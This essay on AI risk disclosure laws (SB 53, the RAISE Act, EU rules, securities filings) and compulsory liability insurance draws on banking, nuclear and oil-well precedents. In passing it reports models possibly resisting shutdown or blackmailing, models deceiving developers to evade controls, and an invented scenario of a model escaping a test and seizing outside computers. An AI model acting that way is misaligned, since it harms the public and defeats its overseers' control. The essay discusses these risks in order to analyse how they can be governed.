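Polinsky and Shavell find that strict liability removes the conflict between requiring firms to disclose risks and encouraging them to study those risks. Customers who expect full compensation for any harm don't mind how risky the product is, so the firm has no reason to hide its results. A firm that expects to pay for accidents also wants to know how to prevent them. This argument for combining disclosure with liability weakens when the harm exceeds what the firm can pay.

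A legislature can also require companies to research the risks. This works well for crash tests, where everyone agrees on what to measure, but an AI developer told to look for unknown dangers can choose easy tests. A developer that knows less can also make reassuring statements with less legal risk, because California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

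### The disclosure rules

The table compares four sets of rules that apply to frontier developers: SB 53, using the text in AGORA; the amended RAISE Act, using New York State Senate bill S. 8828; US securities law; and the EU's AI Act and code of practice.

| | US securities law | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must disclose** | Companies that sell shares to the public | Developers with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
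| **To whom** | Investors, through public filings | The public, with confidential reports to the Office of Emergency Services | The public, with confidential reports to an office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office, with published summaries where necessary |
| **Threshold for catastrophe** | None; the risk must matter to investors | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | The same | No number; the harm must be able to spread on a large scale |
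| **Maximum penalty** | Compensation for investors' losses, plus government penalties | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater |
| **Status** | In force | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

The two state laws are nearly identical because New York rewrote its act after passing it. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both laws require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. New York's requirements are somewhat stricter, since the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. New York also gives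 developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

The two laws' definition of catastrophic risk leaves out some very large accidents. The harm has to come from a model that gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A coding agent that accidentally puts a bug into a payment network does none of these things, so neither law requires the developer to assess that risk, even if the bug could cause $100 billion in losses.

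The incident rules also leave out many near misses. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. If nobody is hurt, a model's behavior usually counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The scope is uncertain, but OpenAI could argue that the rules don't cover the Hugging Face intrusion. The EU code also calls for developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches, which should cover more of these cases.

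Customers may never learn which developer reported an incident. Both states keep incident reports out of public records and publish only anonymized, aggregated information once a year, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed report could show an attacker how to repeat the incident. But while regulators can use the reports, customers can't leave a developer they can't identify, so this part of the laws supports regulation much more than market discipline.

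The state fines are tiny for companies of this size. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. In the running example, a developer that skipped the safety measure and lied about it would risk a $1 million fine in California to save $1 billion a year. Being caught could cost it far more through lost trust or later lawsuits, but neither state law lets private victims sue over a violation. An EU fine could be much larger. According to thezvi, Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026 was $35 billion, and 3% of that is about $1 billion.

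The EU rules also come closest to requiring a probability estimate. Under the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a developer estimates how likely and how severe each systemic risk is, in numbers or in words, and reports the results to the AI Office. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but developers that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act in some other way. The EU's computing threshold is also lower, so its presumption of systemic risk covers models trained on between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, which don't count as frontier models under the state laws.

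### What Anthropic told investors

Securities law has produced the longest list of AI risks. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in late October 2026, devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to them, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

In its IPO filing, Anthropic said that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic also warned that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them properly. It acknowledged that it makes judgment calls about which models are safe to release and might get them wrong, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports.

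The passage on insurance is more informative than most. According to the National Law Review, Anthropic said that its existing cover might be insufficient and that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. An investor can conclude that the company might have to bear much of any such loss itself. But Anthropic gave no probability for a catastrophe, so the investor can't work out how much the shares should be worth or whether Anthropic is more dangerous than its rivals. Anthropic's longer list of risks might mean that it runs greater risks, is more candid, or has more cautious lawyers.

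Long lists of risks also protect the company. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a false or misleading prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. In principle, they could claim up to the full price they paid, which was about $81 billion in Anthropic's offering. It is much harder for them to sue over a danger the company clearly warned them about. Lawyers therefore have good reason to add warnings, since an unnecessary one costs almost nothing and leaving one out could cost billions. thezvi complains that much of Anthropic's filing is boilerplate, and that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger.

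Research suggests that risk-factor disclosures can still inform investors. Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings*, found that riskier firms disclosed more about risk and that investors took the disclosures into account. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, found stronger market reactions when firms gave specifics such as names, places and amounts. But Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019), in *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, found that investors reacted less to new risk factors after the 2008 financial crisis. Investors seem to learn more from specific warnings than from long ones. These studies mostly concern ordinary business risks, and investors may find it harder to interpret a warning about something that has never happened.

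A better prospectus would still leave out much of what society needs to know, because securities law protects investors. The US Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that whether an uncertain event is material depends on how likely it is and how large it would be for the company. In the running example, a 1% chance of losing $40 billion costs the developer an average of $400 million a year, about 0.02% of Anthropic's value after its first day of trading. Investors might reasonably regard that as minor, although the same risk costs society an average of $4 billion a year.

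### Bank disclosures before and after 2008

Before the financial crisis, large banks published figures on their trading risks, usually value at risk. A bank that reports a one-day value at risk of $100 million at the 99% level expects to lose more than $100 million on one trading day in a hundred. The figure does not show whether the loss on that day would be $110 million or $10 billion, so it omits the part of the risk that can ruin a bank.

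Pérignon and Smith (2010), in *The Level and Quality of Value-at-Risk Disclosure by Commercial Banks*, found that banks disclosed more about value at risk over the decade to 2005 but that the quality of the figures didn't improve. Most banks calculated them from recent market movements, which did little to predict how much their trading results would vary. In a calm period, the method also makes a bank look safe just when its managers may be taking on more risk.

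This weakness persisted after the crisis. In April 2012 JPMorgan Chase reported an average value at risk of $67 million for the office that managed its spare cash. A month later it abandoned the new model that had produced that figure, returned to the old one and raised the figure to $129 million. The office's trades eventually lost more than $6 billion.

US regulators had more success with a different kind of disclosure. In early 2009 they asked what the 19 largest US bank holding companies would lose in a severe recession, with unemployment above 10% and house prices falling sharply. They applied the same scenario to every bank, examined confidential data on loans and published each bank's results. The banks' projected losses came to about $600 billion, and ten banks had to raise a total of $75 billion.

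*The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, 2010) used an event study to test whether investors learned anything from the stress test. Investors had already worked out which banks would need more capital, but not how much. Share prices fell at banks whose shortfalls were larger than expected. This is good evidence that investors can learn something new from a credible estimate of losses in a disaster, even about companies they follow closely.

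The government had also promised to provide capital if private investors wouldn't, which helped keep bad results from causing a panic. European regulators had less credibility. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed their test in July 2011 but needed a government rescue that October. A stress test misleads if its scenario is too mild or leaves out the real danger.

Banks also had decades of data on how many borrowers default in a recession. Nobody has similar data on AI disasters, so a stress test for developers would rely much more on judgment. The test could still give every developer the same scenario, such as the theft of its most capable model, and outsiders could examine the answers.

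### Who checks a developer's account

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much an outside check can add. One question was whether AI had begun to dramatically speed up Anthropic's own research. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that the company had set a threshold at which AI would let it make two years' progress in one. By that point, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development. In August Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold.

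METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and conducted about 15 interviews with staff. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

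This doesn't prove that Anthropic deliberately misled anyone. The evidence was hard to interpret, and METR's own staff hadn't expected so much acceleration, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But a developer that underestimates how fast its models are improving may delay precautions it has promised, and outsiders who see only the public report have no way to notice.

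METR could find the problem because Anthropic gave it access, but Anthropic also controlled what METR could publish. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to reveal that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Readers therefore know that some evidence is hidden, but they have to trust METR's judgment about it.

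An earlier review had weaker terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. But a company with a veto can allow favorable reviews and block damaging ones, so the public would learn less from the reviews it saw.

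SB 53 and the RAISE Act handle redactions somewhat better. In the documents it must publish, a developer may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full version for five years. Both laws require developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model, but neither law requires an outside audit.

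The six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 promised to hire independent outside auditors. What auditors report can depend heavily on who chooses and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this at factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were higher. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

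Auditing AI developers would be harder than auditing factory pollution, because experts disagree about what to measure. The Gujarat result still supports having someone other than the developer choose and pay the auditor. METR takes no payment for its work, but developers give it free access to their models, and it needs their permission to evaluate their models again.

### What a useful disclosure would contain

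Readers can't tell from a verbal rating whether a developer should buy the safety measure. In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating for one kind of risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is. If "low" means a 0.1% yearly chance of a $400 billion disaster, halving that chance is worth $200 million a year to society. If it means 1%, halving it is worth $2 billion a year. The $1 billion measure is therefore worth its price only in the second case.

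The following invented entries show what the developer in the running example could publish instead.

| Item | What the developer might publish |
|---|---|
| **Scenario** | A model escapes from a test, takes over computers at other companies and shuts down payment networks for a week. |
| **Probability range** | Between 0.3% and 3% a year, with a best estimate of 1% |
| **Loss range** | Between $50 billion and $1 trillion in total harm, with a best estimate of $400 billion, of which the developer would bear $40 billion |
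| **Method** | A 10% yearly chance of escape, a 20% chance that staff don't stop it in time, and a 50% chance that it then causes the disaster |
| **Near misses** | Every escape in the past year, how staff discovered it, and how many test runs they searched |
| **Dissent** | Two of nine assessors put the probability above 3%, because they doubt that staff would notice an escape. |

The method lets outsiders challenge the developer's estimate. Multiplying the three probabilities gives its figure of 1%. If its models had escaped four times that year, readers would have good reason to doubt that the chance of escape was only 10%. Raising that probability alone to nearly 100% would increase the yearly risk of disaster to about 10%. The developer might reply that the four escapes were minor and that staff would have caught a dangerous one. The argument would then be about the second step, and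 tests could help settle it.

The ranges are wide, as they should be. Halving the risk is worth between $75 million and $15 billion a year to society. A reader can see from this which uncertainties matter enough to justify more research, but can't be certain that the safety measure is worth $1 billion.

Working out how a disaster could happen can be useful even if the resulting probability deserves little confidence, which partly answers the objection that such numbers would be guesses presented as science. The nuclear industry faced the same criticism. In 1975 a US government study led by Norman Rasmussen combined the probabilities of smaller failures to estimate the chance of a reactor core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. A review panel later concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement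 of the summary in January 1979. But the study had also drawn attention to small leaks and human error, both of which contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island two months later.

Publishing dissent would help correct false confidence, because a single agreed figure hides how much the assessors differ. Managers would also find it harder to ignore an inconvenient expert. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with directors every quarter, except with a director whom the report accuses. These rules help dissent reach people who can act on it, but investors and customers won't normally hear about it.

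Honest estimates could also be used against the developer in court. After a disaster, victims' lawyers would quote the 1% estimate as proof that managers had known the risk and skipped the safety measure. That gives managers a good reason to take the measure, but also a reason to choose a lower estimate or make none at all. US securities law already offers companies some protection for forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, although the statutory protection excludes initial public offerings. A legislature could similarly protect good-faith risk estimates from claims that they were misleading, while leaving the developer liable for the disaster itself.

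Some details should stay secret, especially if they would help someone build a weapon or attack the developer. The public version could describe the kind of scenario, the ranges of estimates and any dissent, while a regulator or insurer could see the whole analysis. An insurer would have a particularly strong reason to question a risk estimate that was too low, because it would lose money by relying on it.

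## How compulsory insurance changes a firm's incentives

An insurer that thinks a developer's risk estimate is too low can charge more for cover. The developer then pays for the risk every year instead of only after a disaster. If the law makes insurance compulsory, the developer can't avoid the charge by going uninsured.

### Turning a rare loss into a yearly cost

Suppose the law requires the developer in the running example to buy $20 billion of liability insurance, roughly the most that any single company can get. With a 1% yearly chance of disaster, the insurer would pay out $200 million a year on average, so that is the fair premium before its costs and profit. If the developer adopts the safety measure and the insurer can confirm it, the fair premium falls to $100 million. The developer saves that $100 million every year, even if no disaster ever happens, so a chief executive who plans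 to leave within five years will still see the saving in the accounts.

But the saving doesn't always give the developer an extra reason to be careful. The table shows the most it would spend each year on the safety measure in two cases. In the first, a disaster would cost the developer $40 billion, which it could pay, and at least half of that would be insured damages. In the second, it would owe the full $400 billion but is worth only $100 billion.

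| | No insurance | $20 billion of cover, premium reflects the measure | $20 billion of cover, premium ignores the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Owes $40 billion and can pay** | $200 million | $200 million | $100 million |
| **Owes $400 billion, worth $100 billion** | $500 million | about $600 million | about $499 million |

If a developer can pay the damages it would owe, buying insurance doesn't increase its incentive to adopt the safety measure. The measure lowers its premium by $100 million, but the developer no longer has to fear paying $20 billion in damages itself, and the two effects cancel out. If the developer can't pay, the insurer gives victims money they would never have received, so the premium saving is a new incentive.

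The measure costs $1 billion a year, so the developer rejects it in every case in the table. The developer worth $100 billion would adopt it only if the law required about $100 billion of cover, five times as much as it could buy, and the premium depended on how much care it took.

Insurance also can't make up for gaps in liability, because a liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. If the developer would lose only $40 billion because most victims have no valid claim, its insurer won't pay those victims either.

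A premium that doesn't fall when a developer adopts safety measures can still be useful if it rises with the amount of dangerous activity. Each additional risky project then raises the premium, so the developer may run fewer of them.

### Moral hazard and the insurer's tools

The last column of the table shows moral hazard, which takes two forms in Shavell (2005), *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. The familiar form affects only a firm that could pay for the harm itself, because insurance covers part of its loss. The other affects a firm that an accident would bankrupt with or without insurance, because paying the premium leaves it with slightly less money to lose.

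The second form hardly matters for rare disasters. The developer worth $100 billion pays a premium of $200 million, which lowers the safety measure's value to it by only $1 million a year. Insuring this developer therefore does little damage to its incentive, even if the insurer never checks its precautions, and victims receive up to $20 billion more. Insurance is riskier when the developer could pay for the losses itself, as the largest AI companies could for losses of $20 billion. An insurer that didn't check precautions would halve the incentive of the developer in the first row.

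Insurers have several ways to limit the damage. The table draws on Trout's list.

| Tool | How it encourages care | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Deductible** | The firm pays the first part of any loss itself. | The firm is uninsured for that part, and may be unable to pay it. |
| **Premium based on care** | A safer firm pays less each year. | The insurer has to judge how much each precaution helps. |
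| **Inspection** | The insurer checks what the firm does between accidents. | Inspecting many small customers costs too much. |
| **Conditions of cover** | The firm must adopt certain precautions to get a policy. | The firm may do only what is on the list. |
| **Refusal to pay** | A grossly negligent firm loses its cover. | Victims may go unpaid. |
| **Safety research** | The insurer finds cheaper ways to prevent accidents. | Competing insurers benefit without paying. |
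| **Refusal to insure** | The most dangerous firms can't get a policy. | Under a mandate, a private company can shut a firm down. |

Suppose the insurer of the developer that can pay sets a $10 billion deductible within the $20 billion policy, and the premium still doesn't reflect the safety measure. The developer would bear $30 billion of the $40 billion loss, so the measure would be worth $150 million a year to it instead of $100 million. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz rightly object that a deductible isn't really a way for insurers to make firms careful, because it works by removing some of the insurance. But it still lets an insurer cover the rest of the loss without destroying the firm's incentive.

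Insurers can reduce risk further by monitoring the people they cover. Trout cites a US study of drivers who let their car insurer track their driving in return for a possible discount. The drivers who volunteered were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer once the insurer was watching. This result may not carry over to AI developers, because braking and speed are easy to measure and an insurer with millions of drivers can learn quickly which habits lead to crashes.

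### Requiring assets instead of insurance

A law can also require firms to hold enough money to pay for the harm they might do. If the developer were liable for the full $400 billion and had to hold at least $200 billion, it would value the safety measure at $1 billion a year or more, enough to cover the measure's cost. The government would not need an insurer to check the developer's precautions, but smaller developers, including careful ones whose models were worth the risk, would have to raise the money or leave the industry.

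Shavell compares requiring firms to hold a minimum amount of assets with requiring them to buy insurance. When insurers can observe how much care a firm takes, the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement. A firm with modest assets can then stay in business by buying insurance, and it pays a lower premium if it takes more care. When insurers can't observe care, either requirement may be better.

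One of Shavell's examples shows how an insurance requirement can do worse than an asset requirement. Suppose an accident would do $100 million of harm, and a precaution costing $2.49 million would cut its probability from 15% to 10%. A firm with $50 million in assets will take the precaution, because it reduces the firm's expected loss by $2.5 million. A firm with $20 million won't, because its expected loss would fall by only $1 million. An asset requirement of $50 million keeps out the smaller firm without affecting the larger one. An insurance requirement high enough to keep out the smaller firm would cost the larger one at least $4 million in premiums. With at most $46 million left to lose, the larger firm would gain at most $2.3 million from the precaution, so it would stop taking it.

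The example depends on accidents being frequent and the precaution being only just worth taking. If the chance of disaster is 1%, the premium is too small a share of the developer's wealth to have much effect. The stronger argument for an asset requirement is that some developers can pay for much of the harm themselves, and insurance from an insurer that does not monitor them closely would cover losses they now have reason to prevent.

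The best requirement may also depend on what the firm can control. Shavell assumes that care makes an accident less likely. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (2019), assume that care makes the harm smaller, and find that a complete ban on people who can't pay may be best. Trout reads the two papers as suggesting that asset requirements may suit injurers who control how likely an accident is, and insurance may suit those who control how much harm it does. An AI developer can make an accident less likely with better tests before release, and can limit the harm with a faster way to shut down a runaway model.

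Shavell adds that neither requirement is desirable when a firm harms only its own customers, though this depends on customers knowing how large the danger is.

### Insurers as regulators

Insurance can make a firm more careful, but only if the firm was taking too little care to begin with. Trout's test therefore has two steps. The first is to find out how far the firm's care falls short and why, for example because it can't pay for a disaster or is racing a competitor. The second is to check whether the insurer's efforts to reduce losses outweigh the moral hazard its policy creates, because insurance reduces harm overall only if they do. Trout expects the most room for improvement where rare, large accidents hurt outsiders.

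In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that a regulator needs a great deal of information to set standards, decide who may operate and measure harm, and that private insurers are often better than government at collecting it. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they add that government regulators, unlike insurers, aren't paid for performance.

An insurer may also gain from a precaution that no single customer would pay for. A fire-resistant house makes neighbouring houses safer too, so an insurer that covers the whole street saves money on all of them. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes how fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. State and local governments still base many of their fire codes on its model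 codes. Trout gives the example of factories, where insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers after US states in the 1910s made employers pay for workplace injuries. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, but machines and working practices also changed in those years, so insurers were not responsible for the whole decline.

Abraham and Schwarcz make the opposing case in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). They accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm, but think that most of what insurers do only offsets the moral hazard that insurance creates. An insurer that pays to discover a better precaution may lose its safer customers to a rival that offers them a lower premium. Insurers can also profit from high risks if they charge high enough premiums, and they would have little business if there were no accidents.

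Liability insurers are also tempted to reduce what they pay without reducing harm. Trout cites research finding that insurers covering discrimination claims mostly taught employers how to avoid lawsuits rather than how to run a fairer workplace.

Even a diligent insurer has a limited interest in safety, because it cares only about the losses it covers. In the running example, an insurer with a $20 billion policy saves an average of $100 million a year if the developer adopts the safety measure, while society gains $2 billion. Because the measure costs $1 billion, both the insurer and the developer would rather add $100 million to the premium than have the developer adopt it. If the insurer did insist on the measure, a competitor could offer a policy without that condition. Insurers can force a developer to act by refusing cover, but they will use that power mainly for precautions that are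 cheap compared with the size of the policy.

Insurers may also be the wrong institutions to hold this power. CSIS notes that they are not democratically accountable and don't have to consider losses other than their own, but it counters that legislation is often politically impossible or out of date by the time it passes.

### Oil wells in Texas

The best evidence on compulsory cover comes from the Texas oil industry. Producers are supposed to plug their wells when they finish with them, because an unplugged well can contaminate groundwater. Small producers could instead go bankrupt and leave the wells to the state. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring all producers to post a bond or similar security against cleanup costs. If a producer fails to clean up, the company that issued the bond pays the state.

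Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the requirement's effect using the way Texas phased it in. Each producer had to comply when it renewed its yearly licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so producers couldn't choose when the rule would apply to them.

Many small producers left the industry. In a sample of established producers in Boomhower's online appendix, about 15% left in the year the rule took effect, up from 9% the year before. Among the smallest fifth the rate rose from 17% to 28%, while among the largest fifth it stayed at 7%. The smallest 80% of producers also cut their output by about 5% when the rule began to apply to them, but not when they renewed their licences in other years.

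The environment benefited because departing producers abandoned fewer wells for the state to deal with, about three a month, down from about 16 before the rule, and violations of environmental rules fell by about 23%. Most of the lost production moved to larger producers with better records.

According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the price of cover depended on a producer's finances and safety record, and the small producers with the worst records left the market. The insurance requirement therefore worked partly by making producers more careful and partly by removing careless ones, as an asset requirement would.

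This is strong evidence that firms behave differently when they have to pay for the damage they cause, but weaker evidence about disaster insurance. A company that pays out on a bond can normally demand the money back from the producer, which limits moral hazard. Plugging a well is also a predictable expense with a known price, and state inspectors can check whether a producer has done it.

The improvement didn't last in Texas. A state programme to plug orphan wells, which have no solvent owner, helped reduce their number from 18,000 in 2002 to 7,000 in 2010. By August 2015 it had risen to 9,715, according to the law firm Graves Dougherty Hearon & Moody's summary of a state review. The review concluded that the required bonds didn't reflect the risk that a producer would abandon its wells. A producer with 99 wells could cover them all with a $50,000 bond, or about $505 a well. The Texas Tribune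 (2025) reported nearly 8,900 orphan wells.

Low bonds also let large producers escape responsibility for their wells. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026) reports on a study of four states, including Texas, which found that large companies pass low-value wells to smaller, less profitable companies and that these transfers are associated with greater environmental risk.

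Underground fuel tanks provide a closer test of whether premiums themselves encourage care. Trout cites work by Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White on what happened when Michigan closed a state fund that had paid for leaks. Tank owners then had to buy private insurance, which cost more for riskier tanks. Leaks fell by more than 20%. An insurer can judge a tank's risk fairly well from its age and construction, so this was an easy risk to price.

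### Nuclear power

US utilities were reluctant to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to carry liability insurance and capped their liability. A pool of insurers that later became American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) provided the coverage. The act now divides the cost of an accident into layers.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount | Does a safer operator pay less? |
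|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | ANI, out of yearly premiums | $500 million per site | Yes. ANI adds a surcharge for plants it rates as riskier. |
| **Second** | Every reactor operator, but only after an accident that exhausts the first layer | About $158 million per reactor, plus a surcharge of up to 5%, in instalments of at most about $25 million a year | No. Every large reactor owes the same. |
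| **Above about $16 billion** | Nobody in advance; Congress has promised to decide how to compensate victims | No fixed amount | No |

ANI employs nuclear engineers who regularly inspect the plants, including their operations and radiation protection. Their findings determine an Engineering Rating Factor, which sets the surcharge. Trout reports that this factor agrees fairly well with the government regulator's reports and with the industry's own safety index, which is usually confidential. The premium therefore varies with how much care the operator takes. But the agreement also means the insurer may add little to what the regulator and the industry's peer inspectors already know.

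ANI's caution looks well judged in hindsight. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers were assuming one serious accident in about 400 years of reactor operation, while the Rasmussen study had estimated one in 20,000. Later accident data were closer to the insurers' figure. But premiums also cover expenses, profit and a margin for uncertainty, so insurers may have expected fewer accidents than the 1981 study inferred.

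The second layer helps victims more than it improves safety. An operator with one reactor would pay only about 1% of that layer after a major accident, whether it or another operator caused it. Most of its reason to be careful comes from the other consequences of an accident, such as losing its reactor and licence. Operators have never had to pay into the second layer. Even the Three Mile Island accident cost the liability insurers only about $71 million.

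Trout gives insurers much of the credit for a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents at US nuclear plants. But government rules and peer inspection improved at the same time, and every plant was insured, so there is no uninsured group to compare them with. The nuclear record shows that insurers can inspect a dangerous technology closely and profit from insuring it for decades, though how many accidents they prevented is much less certain.

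### Cyber insurance

Insurance against hacking and computer failures is a less encouraging precedent. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that insurers learned to sell it profitably without doing much to make their customers safer. Premiums depended mainly on easily checked facts, such as a company's size and industry, so a company that improved its security might see little change in its premium.

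Insurers asked customers about their cybersecurity, and CSIS says the questionnaires became a standard checklist for company IT departments. But CSIS also finds that in about 20 years the industry never built a reliable way to verify the answers. Underwriters could therefore price a customer's risk without being able to reduce it.

Some insurers made it harder for customers to learn from attacks. After an attack, an insurer may supply lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because a written report could become evidence of negligence. This reduces the customer's risk of losing a lawsuit but makes the same attack more likely to happen again.

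Trout first defends cyber insurers by citing their profits. In 2017 they paid out 32 cents in claims for every dollar of premiums, although the NotPetya attack that year cost insurers about $3 billion. This shows that they charged enough, but not that they prevented attacks. Their policies also excluded many catastrophes, and much of the NotPetya bill went to ordinary property insurers, including a $1.4 billion claim by the drug company Merck.

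The rest of Trout's defence is stronger. Claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, as criminals exploited the move to remote work. Insurers now commonly require customers to use multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, and some continuously scan customers' systems for weaknesses. These improvements arrived decades after the first policies, and it is still unclear how many attacks they prevented. Trout also credits laws that force companies to report breaches. An insurer has more reason to prevent breaches when its customers can't hide them.

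### Which risks and which insurers

Insurers work hardest on risks that could ruin them. With small, frequent claims, they can sell policies cheaply, collect data for a few years and adjust the price. They can't safely wait for data on a disaster that would cost billions. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Trout finds that such insurance sometimes makes frequent, minor pollution worse but seems to reduce large accidents such as oil spills. Insurance professionals also told Trout that policies above about $100 million receive far more attention than smaller ones.

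A long delay between the mistake and the claim weakens all the insurer's tools. Workers who breathed asbestos dust in the 1950s and 1960s sued decades later, when some of their employers no longer existed. An insurer can't raise the premium of a company that has closed, and the underwriter who set the premium too low has probably retired. A sudden AI disaster would avoid much of this delay, but a stolen model might cause harm years after the developer's security failed.

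For insurance to encourage care, the insurer also has to be able to observe a firm's precautions, and those precautions have to stay effective. A fuel tank's construction changes slowly, so an insurer's assessment stays accurate for years. Hackers change their methods, so a precaution that worked against them last year may be useless now. AI models change even faster, and an insurer that inspected a developer in January might know little about the model the developer released in June.

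Competition among insurers helps lower prices but can reduce what an insurer gains from making its customers safer. American Nuclear Insurers is the only seller of its kind of cover, so it keeps the savings from better inspections. Trout cites evidence from Swiss housing insurance that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses. A mandate also encourages this investment, because a customer that has become safer can't drop its policy.

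But a monopoly insurer can be a problem when liability depends on negligence. Courts often judge a firm by the usual practice of its industry, so an insurer that covers every firm may prefer to keep that standard low. Under strict liability it gains nothing from doing so, because it pays for the harm even if the firm met the standard.

How well insurance prevents accidents also depends on who owns the insurer. Most of the well-known successes involve mutual insurers, whose customers receive any money saved by preventing accidents. Members also understand each other's work and can put pressure on any who are careless. A captive insurer, which belongs to the company it insures, has little independence, so it may not challenge its parent. A government fund can be even worse if it charges everyone the same. The US fund for oil spills gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel, so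 a careful oil company pays as much per barrel as a careless one.

A mutual insurer would still share its members' priorities. If six developers owned an insurer that covered $20 billion per disaster, they would want it to prevent disasters that raised their premiums or damaged their shared reputation. In a disaster that caused $400 billion of harm, they would have much less reason to let it demand expensive precautions against the $380 billion it didn't cover.

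## Whether AI catastrophes can be insured

AI developers can't currently buy anything close to the $20 billion policy in the earlier examples. Insurers are wary because AI catastrophes lack most of the features that make a risk easy to insure.

### What makes a risk insurable

An insurer can sell cover at a reasonable price if it has many customers whose losses are independent, knows roughly how likely and how large the losses are, can see how careful its customers are, and has enough capital to pay in a bad year. Fire insurance for homes meets all four conditions fairly well.

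Insurers often use a longer list of nine criteria, which the actuary Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. According to CSIS, the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, applied them to generative AI in October 2025. AI failed three, including the criteria on the largest possible loss and on how much insurers know about their customers, and had difficulty meeting five more. That assessment covered everyday AI risks such as hallucinated facts, which are easier to insure than catastrophes.

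Frontier developers are too few to spread the risk among themselves. If six each bought $20 billion of cover against a 1% yearly risk, their fair premiums would total $1.2 billion a year, and one full claim would use up almost 17 years of premiums. Their risks also aren't independent, because they build models in similar ways and an attack that works on one model may work on others.

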